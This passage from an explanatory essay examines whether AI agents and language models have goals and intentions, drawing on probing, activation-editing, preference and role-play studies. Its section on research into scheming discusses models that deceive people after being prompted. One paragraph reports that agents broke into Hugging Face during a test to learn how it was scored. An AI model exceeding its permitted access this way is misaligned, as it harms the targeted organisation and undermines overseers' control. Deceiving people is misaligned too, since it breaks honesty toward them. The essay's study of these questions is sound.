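| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The planned edits worked better than the random edits in every case, though the results with random edits varied widely. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of the agent changing its route. The network's layout mirrors the board, which may make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but it is still unclear whether agents in general learn to plan.

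Even a complete plan doesn't show what the agent's goal is. If all the training levels had used red targets, the agent might have been planning to push boxes either onto targets or onto red squares. Researchers would still have to change the game to find out which.

### A language model finds its way

Language models are much larger and get their task from text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

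The model made more mistakes on larger maps and on maps with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar arrangement. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent in the chest game had a similar bias, but probably because collecting keys had helped it earn points.

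The probes gave a rough picture of what the model represented. Before the model started writing its reasoning, a probe could identify what was on about 70% of the squares. Even on the largest maps, the probe located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, though it was poor at finding walls.

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief, as when a thermostat leaves the boiler off because a lamp is warming its sensor. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one.

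The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Often one or two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even an irrelevant map would make some of the mistakes look right. The real map also explained more of the model's moves overall, about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred location into a single square when they read the decoded map. Allowing several candidate squares made the decoded map fit better, but it would have done the same for almost any map.

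Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly in 66.5% of cases after the model had reasoned, up from 41.5% before it reasoned. At best, probes predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a path often continues in the same direction for several steps.

The most important difference from the Sokoban study is that editing the activations in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect on behaviour. Behaviour changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model computes from the text of the map is close to showing it a different map, so this is weak evidence that it uses an internal one.

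As Millière and Buckner point out, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Causal evidence is possible in language models. For example, erasing information about whether a noun is singular or plural makes a model worse at choosing the matching verb. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have comparable evidence for the map.

### Do larger models have preferences?

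Another approach is to ask language models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain the choices. Larger models made more coherent choices. For example, if they chose A over B and B over C, they were more likely than smaller models to choose A over C.

The models could have failed this test. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, and if a model chose at random within each pair, assigning one number to each outcome would not explain its choices.

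But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) found that the preferences models state can shift with the wording or format of the question. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the assistant in the thermostat household consistently picks a warm nursery over a low gas bill when it has to choose between them, but gives the low bill the higher score when it rates each from one to five. Its answers to one type of question are stable, but that isn't enough to show a stable preference.

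A ranking that stayed the same across formats would be better evidence, and better still if it predicted what the assistant did with the boiler. A model trained on human writing could give coherent answers just by reproducing what people typically say they prefer. That could explain why larger models are more coherent, since they are generally better at reproducing human writing.

### Are their dispositions stable enough?

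Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well from an opening that its training games did not include.

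They conclude that "the data remains inconclusive" on whether language models have stable dispositions to act. As evidence in favour, they point to agents that write software. These agents break a large task into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, and a natural explanation is that they want to do what the user asked. But the user supplied the goal, most sessions start without any memory of earlier ones, and training may have given the model a patchwork of tendencies instead of one coherent set of desires.

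Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, its actions are hard to see as different means to one end. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, so an assistant that plays chess on Monday and writes poetry on Tuesday would be two agents. Or the model might have one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different conversations.

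The reply about separate agents seems more promising, but it still requires goals to be stable within a conversation. If the mother asks for a cool bedroom and then rephrases her request, the assistant shouldn't start heating it. The reply about pleasing the user can fit anything a model does unless somebody specifies what would count as failing to please. Researchers could test it by finding requests where pleasing the user and completing the task require different actions.

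### Actors, characters and minimal agents

Murray Shanahan and colleagues explain the instability differently. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), they recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" to predict what the character will do, without concluding that the model believes or wants anything.

In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending business in its offices. At one point the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. A description of the sort of person who runs a small shop explains that message better than any goal the model could have acted on, and the same kind of explanation works well for some of the other strange things that models write.

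Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally requires somebody to play the role. We can predict how an angry character will behave because a real actor intends to portray anger. If there is no actor behind a chatbot, something else has to explain why the predictions work. One possible explanation is that the model combines patterns from human writing, much as several people can write a story by adding a line each in turn. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a fairly consistent character while they search the web, use tools and respond to new information.

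The theatre comparison also has a practical limit. If an assistant turns the heating off while playing a character who hates waste, the house still gets cold. Calling this role-play may help explain why it happened, and perhaps how to prevent it, but the family still has to use the character's goals to predict what the assistant will do.

Shevlin compares the role-play view with two others. On the *mindless machines* view, a language model only predicts words or multiplies numbers, so it is wrong to talk of its beliefs and desires. He replies that we can describe almost any complex system at several levels. The father would still want a cooler kitchen even if we had a full account of the cells in his brain. His reply answers one argument against machine goals, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has them.

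Shevlin finds it more appealing to treat language models as *minimal cognitive agents*, with limited beliefs and desires but perhaps no emotions or sensations. He argues that we usually attribute beliefs and desires because of how someone tends to behave, whereas pain or nausea seems to depend much more on a particular kind of body and brain. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how widely it affects other reasoning.

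One objection is that chess computers would qualify too. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model can combine information from almost any subject and use it to act. That difference is real, but it is mostly one of range. It doesn't answer the worry about instability, because a system can represent many subjects and still have no settled aims.

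Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that people attribute goals very readily, even to triangles and circles moving around a screen. A chatbot that stays consistent through a long conversation will strengthen the impression that it has goals, but its consistency doesn't show that the impression is right. The warning is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to a fluent assistant, but it is a weaker objection to the maze and Sokoban studies, in which researchers predicted how an edit would change the behaviour and then made the edit.

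### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar criticism of research on *scheming*, which would mean an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were testing. The best-known disappointment was a chimpanzee called Nim. Videos showed that he was largely imitating his teachers' signs.

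The comparison is fair for studies that rely on a few striking transcripts. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it then deceives somebody, they may have prompted much of the deception themselves, as Nim's teachers prompted much of his signing. A control condition with a more neutral instruction would show how much of the deception was due to the original instruction.

However, the comparison is limited because researchers can rerun and edit a model, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. They therefore have less excuse for relying on anecdotes and a better chance of finding a goal if there is one. Weak studies also don't show that models have no goals of their own, since a badly designed test can miss a goal as easily as it can produce false evidence of one.

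In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. If that is right, similar agents should be much less interested in breaking in when they already know how the scoring works. Researchers could check this in a closed simulation.

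## Can a learned system have intentions as well as goals?

People have many goals that they never act on. The father in the thermostat household can want both a seaside holiday and a new boiler, even though he can only pay for one. Once he decides on the holiday, he has an *intention*, a commitment to an action or plan that steers his later reasoning and conduct. Michael Bratman describes what an intention adds to a goal in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The father stops comparing boilers and won't reopen the question without a reason, such as the old boiler breaking down. He also works out the means, such as which week to go and which ferry to take, and rules out conflicting plans, such as ordering the boiler anyway.

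Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from what people do rather than what they plan. She holds that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason and not just a cause. If the father's sleeve catches the dial and his wife asks why he turned the heating off, he can answer "I didn't know I had", which denies that the question applies. "No particular reason" doesn't deny this, because he is still treating the act as something he could have had a reason for.

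A chatbot will nearly always answer a "why?" question, but its answer may not give the real reason. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased language models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. People also make up reasons after they act, so this doesn't show that models never act for reasons, but researchers can't find out whether they do just by asking them.

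### Cooling the room and waking the father

Suppose a reward-trained controller can cool the bedroom by running a fan. The fan's noise also wakes the father, who is a light sleeper. The controller correctly predicts both results. Did it intend both?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if, were that outcome certain anyway, some other action would have been just as good for it:

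$$U(\text{chosen action}) \leq U(\text{other action, with the outcome certain anyway})$$

U is the reward the agent expects. Suppose the controller earns 10 points for a cool bedroom, loses 1 for running the fan, and neither gains nor loses points for the father's sleep.

| What is certain anyway | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The bedroom will be cool | 9 | 10 |
| The father will wake up | 9 | 0 |

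The controller intends to cool the bedroom, because it would do better to leave the fan off if the bedroom were going to be cool anyway. Waking the father is a side effect, because the controller would have the same reason to run the fan even if the baby were going to wake him anyway.

Waking him can also be a means. Suppose there is no fan, but the controller can beep until the father gets up and opens a window, and beeping again loses it 1 point. The controller intends to wake him, because if he would be awake and open the window anyway, it would earn 10 points by staying silent and only 9 by beeping.

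The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose the fan also dries the air, which earns another 4 points, so running it earns 13. If only the cool bedroom were certain, leaving the fan off would earn 10, so the controller would still run it. Cooling the room would fail the test even though it was the main reason for running the fan. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were certain to happen anyway. With both cool and dry air certain, leaving the fan off earns 14, so the controller intends both. Waking the father isn't in the set because adding it makes no difference.

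Intention also depends on what the agent believes. The paper uses an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

A side effect can still be the agent's fault. Some legal definitions of intent include *indirect intent*, which covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A controller that knowingly wakes the father every night is bad whether or not it intends to wake him.

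### Trying the test on GPT-4

Researchers usually can't see what a system believes or how it values outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which researchers make an outcome certain and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only to do better. The household's scheduling thermostat doesn't intend a cool bedroom under this version, because it turns the heating down at 22:00 even if the bedroom is already cool.

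Ward and colleagues applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-4. They told the model to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. By the test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When the instructions added that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", the model steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana".

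Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have already recognised them, and the mention of C-4 made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. One could test this by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal.

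These are single conversations with a model from 2023, so they only illustrate the method. To use the method, we also have to decide what counts as a change in behaviour. If a thermostat switches the boiler off because an electric heater has warmed the room, we could say that it has changed its behaviour or that it has applied the same rule to a new temperature. The same ambiguity arises when a language model reads a new prompt, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well words like "policy" fit language models.

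Their definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future, Bratman's main concern. They still argue that it includes commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy has also chosen its later actions. That doesn't seem to follow, since an agent can choose a plan and then not keep to it. The father's October plan to keep the house at 17 °C covered every evening until the holiday, but he abandoned it most nights.

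### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best evidence that language models form something like a plan comes from poetry. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, so it could in principle reach the end of a line before choosing a rhyme. To test whether this happens, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Maar and colleagues, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

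Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations at the line break contained components that represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The rest of the line changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme or fit the context, by adding a component for that word.

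Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. They therefore tested 23 openly available models with a simpler method. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they computed a model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with each word and took the difference. They added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activations at a single point, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

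The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the models to complete what was left. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

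Similar edits worked for questions. A model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, and an edit at the question mark could change both the answer and the words leading up to it.

One weakness is that an edit at the last word of the first line may change the model's record of how that line ended. The model could then work out a new rhyme as it went along, without planning one. The preparation in the middle of the line is evidence against this, but a model could also prepare by reconsidering the rhyme at every word. The "green" experiment is harder to explain this way, because no mistake about the first line would make "green" a good rhyme for "grab it".

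### Does the state direct the words or only predict them?

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether states like these are intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, an interview about his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. If there is no beer in the fridge, he should give up the belief, whereas the intention should lead him to put some in.

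Many internal states could be mere forecasts. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues could predict how long a model's answer would be, and which multiple-choice option it would end with, from the model's activations before it began answering. But, as with any probe, this shows only that the activations contain the information.

Changing the "rabbit" state changes the line, so the state helps determine what the model writes. But this is weaker evidence of an intention than it would be in a person, because a language model writes by predicting text. If a state represents that the poem will probably end in "rabbit", the model will write words that lead there, whether we call the state a forecast or a plan.

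Researchers could try to distinguish a forecast from a commitment by waiting until the model has settled on "rabbit", then inserting "His hunger was a powerful" as the start of its second line, which makes "habit" the easier ending. If "rabbit" was only a forecast, the model should switch to "habit", but if it was a commitment, there would be some resistance to switching, perhaps an added clause that still ends in "rabbit". Switching wouldn't rule out an intention, however, because people also change their plans when a better option appears.

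Williams compares two kinds of internal state with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to his abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the states resemble intentions in many, perhaps surprising, respects but also differ from human intentions in important ways. He doubts that the question has a clean yes or no answer. That seems right, since a state can direct behaviour, prompt further planning or resist reconsideration without doing all three. The rhyme studies provide evidence that internal states direct behaviour, but little evidence about whether those states resist reconsideration.

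Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to give the results we need, and that this research should be grounded in behaviour.

### Would the plan survive an interruption?

In their 2023 paper on role play, Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a test that lasts longer than a one-line rhyme, the game of twenty questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names it. If the user has it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" both times, whereas the chatbot had answered consistently without settling on an object.

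Agents that write their plans down should be better at keeping to them. If the assistant writes "use the fan, not the window" in its notes, it can reread the note after a distraction, or in a new session if the notes are in a file. People use diaries in the same way. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) nevertheless holds that only humans have beliefs and desires that involve a commitment made in language. The assistant might follow a note just as readily if somebody else had written it, which is one reason to hesitate before saying that it has made such a commitment.

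Sticking to a plan is also easy to confuse with working out the same plan again. If the fan is clearly better than the window, an assistant that has forgotten its plan will choose the fan again. Everitt and colleagues interrupted models with Wikipedia passages during some of their tower-building tasks, but they scored the towers, and those scores can't show whether a model kept its plan or made a new one.

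A better test would offer two equally good plans. Suppose the assistant chooses the fan half the time when it starts fresh. Researchers could let it choose, then interrupt it with an unrelated question, move the task to a new conversation, or end the session and start another. If it kept its earlier choice nearly every time, something must have preserved the decision, and removing the notes would show whether they did. The researchers should also give it a good reason to change its mind, such as the fan waking the baby. An assistant that still kept the fan running would be stubborn, which Bratman's account of intention doesn't require.

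### Is drawing a word the same as choosing it?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no such experiment could show that a language model makes the kind of commitments that moral responsibility requires. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. On his account, an author must be able to take the act as their own and answer for it, which requires that their thoughts mean something to them. He follows Searle in holding that a model's words have only derived meaning, which comes from the people who use and interpret them.

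He is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but the draw is only the last step in producing a word. Developers can have the model always take the most probable word instead, and something still has to determine which word that is. In the rhyme experiments, a state that represented the end of the line partly determined it. If a language model makes anything like a choice, it is more likely to happen there than in the draw.

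Keshet would reply that such a state is still the product of statistical patterns, and that even models that write out several lines of reasoning only select among them by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. But he describes models as learning to predict human text without sampling from their own output, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where developers train models on the models' own answers. This doesn't prove that a model has reasons of its own, but on Dretske's account this kind of training history could provide them.

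Keshet also gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later, in another context, justifies breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two. He offers this as an illustration, not a test result. Plenty of people do the same, but we can usually hold them to what they said before, which we can't do with a chatbot that has no memory of the earlier conversation.

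His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than an intention. A toddler who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits has a plan and keeps to it, but few people would blame her as they would an adult. A model could likewise have intentions in Bratman's sense without being morally responsible for anything.

### Meaning something by it

Intentions also matter for whether a chatbot's words mean anything. When a person says *A bat is stuck in the window*, whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment seems to depend on which one they intended to talk about. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* uses this example to argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have even a literal meaning. It argues that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that what they write therefore means nothing, however useful it is to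 readers.

One reply is that words can get their meaning from the language community. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the view that a model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states. This reply works well for "Paris is in France", but less well for "the bat", which has two meanings in English.

Another reply is that models may have the intentions, at least in a weak sense. Suppose the assistant tells the father that a bat is stuck in the window and suggests calling a wildlife charity. The suggestion shows that "bat" means the animal. If researchers found an internal state that distinguished the animal from a cricket bat, and changing it made the assistant suggest fetching a ladder and a cricket bag instead, that state would play part of the role that an intention plays in a speaker. Models can also invent a name for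 something they have just made, such as a new file, and keep using it correctly, and that name can't have got its reference from human writing.

Speakers usually want to do more than refer to the right thing. On a traditional account, asserting something involves intending the listener to believe it. Frankish similarly says that people answer questions because they want to help and believe that their words will do so. Even when he takes Dennett's intentional stance towards language models, he concludes that they perform only one type of intentional action. Williams and Tim Bayne, whose paper PhilPeople also summarises, suggest an intermediate category, *proto-assertion*, based on how children come to make assertions.

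Ward and colleagues' test could help here too. If the father already knew about the bat, an assistant trying to inform him would have no reason to mention it. If it told him anyway, in the same words, it may only have been producing the sort of message assistants send.
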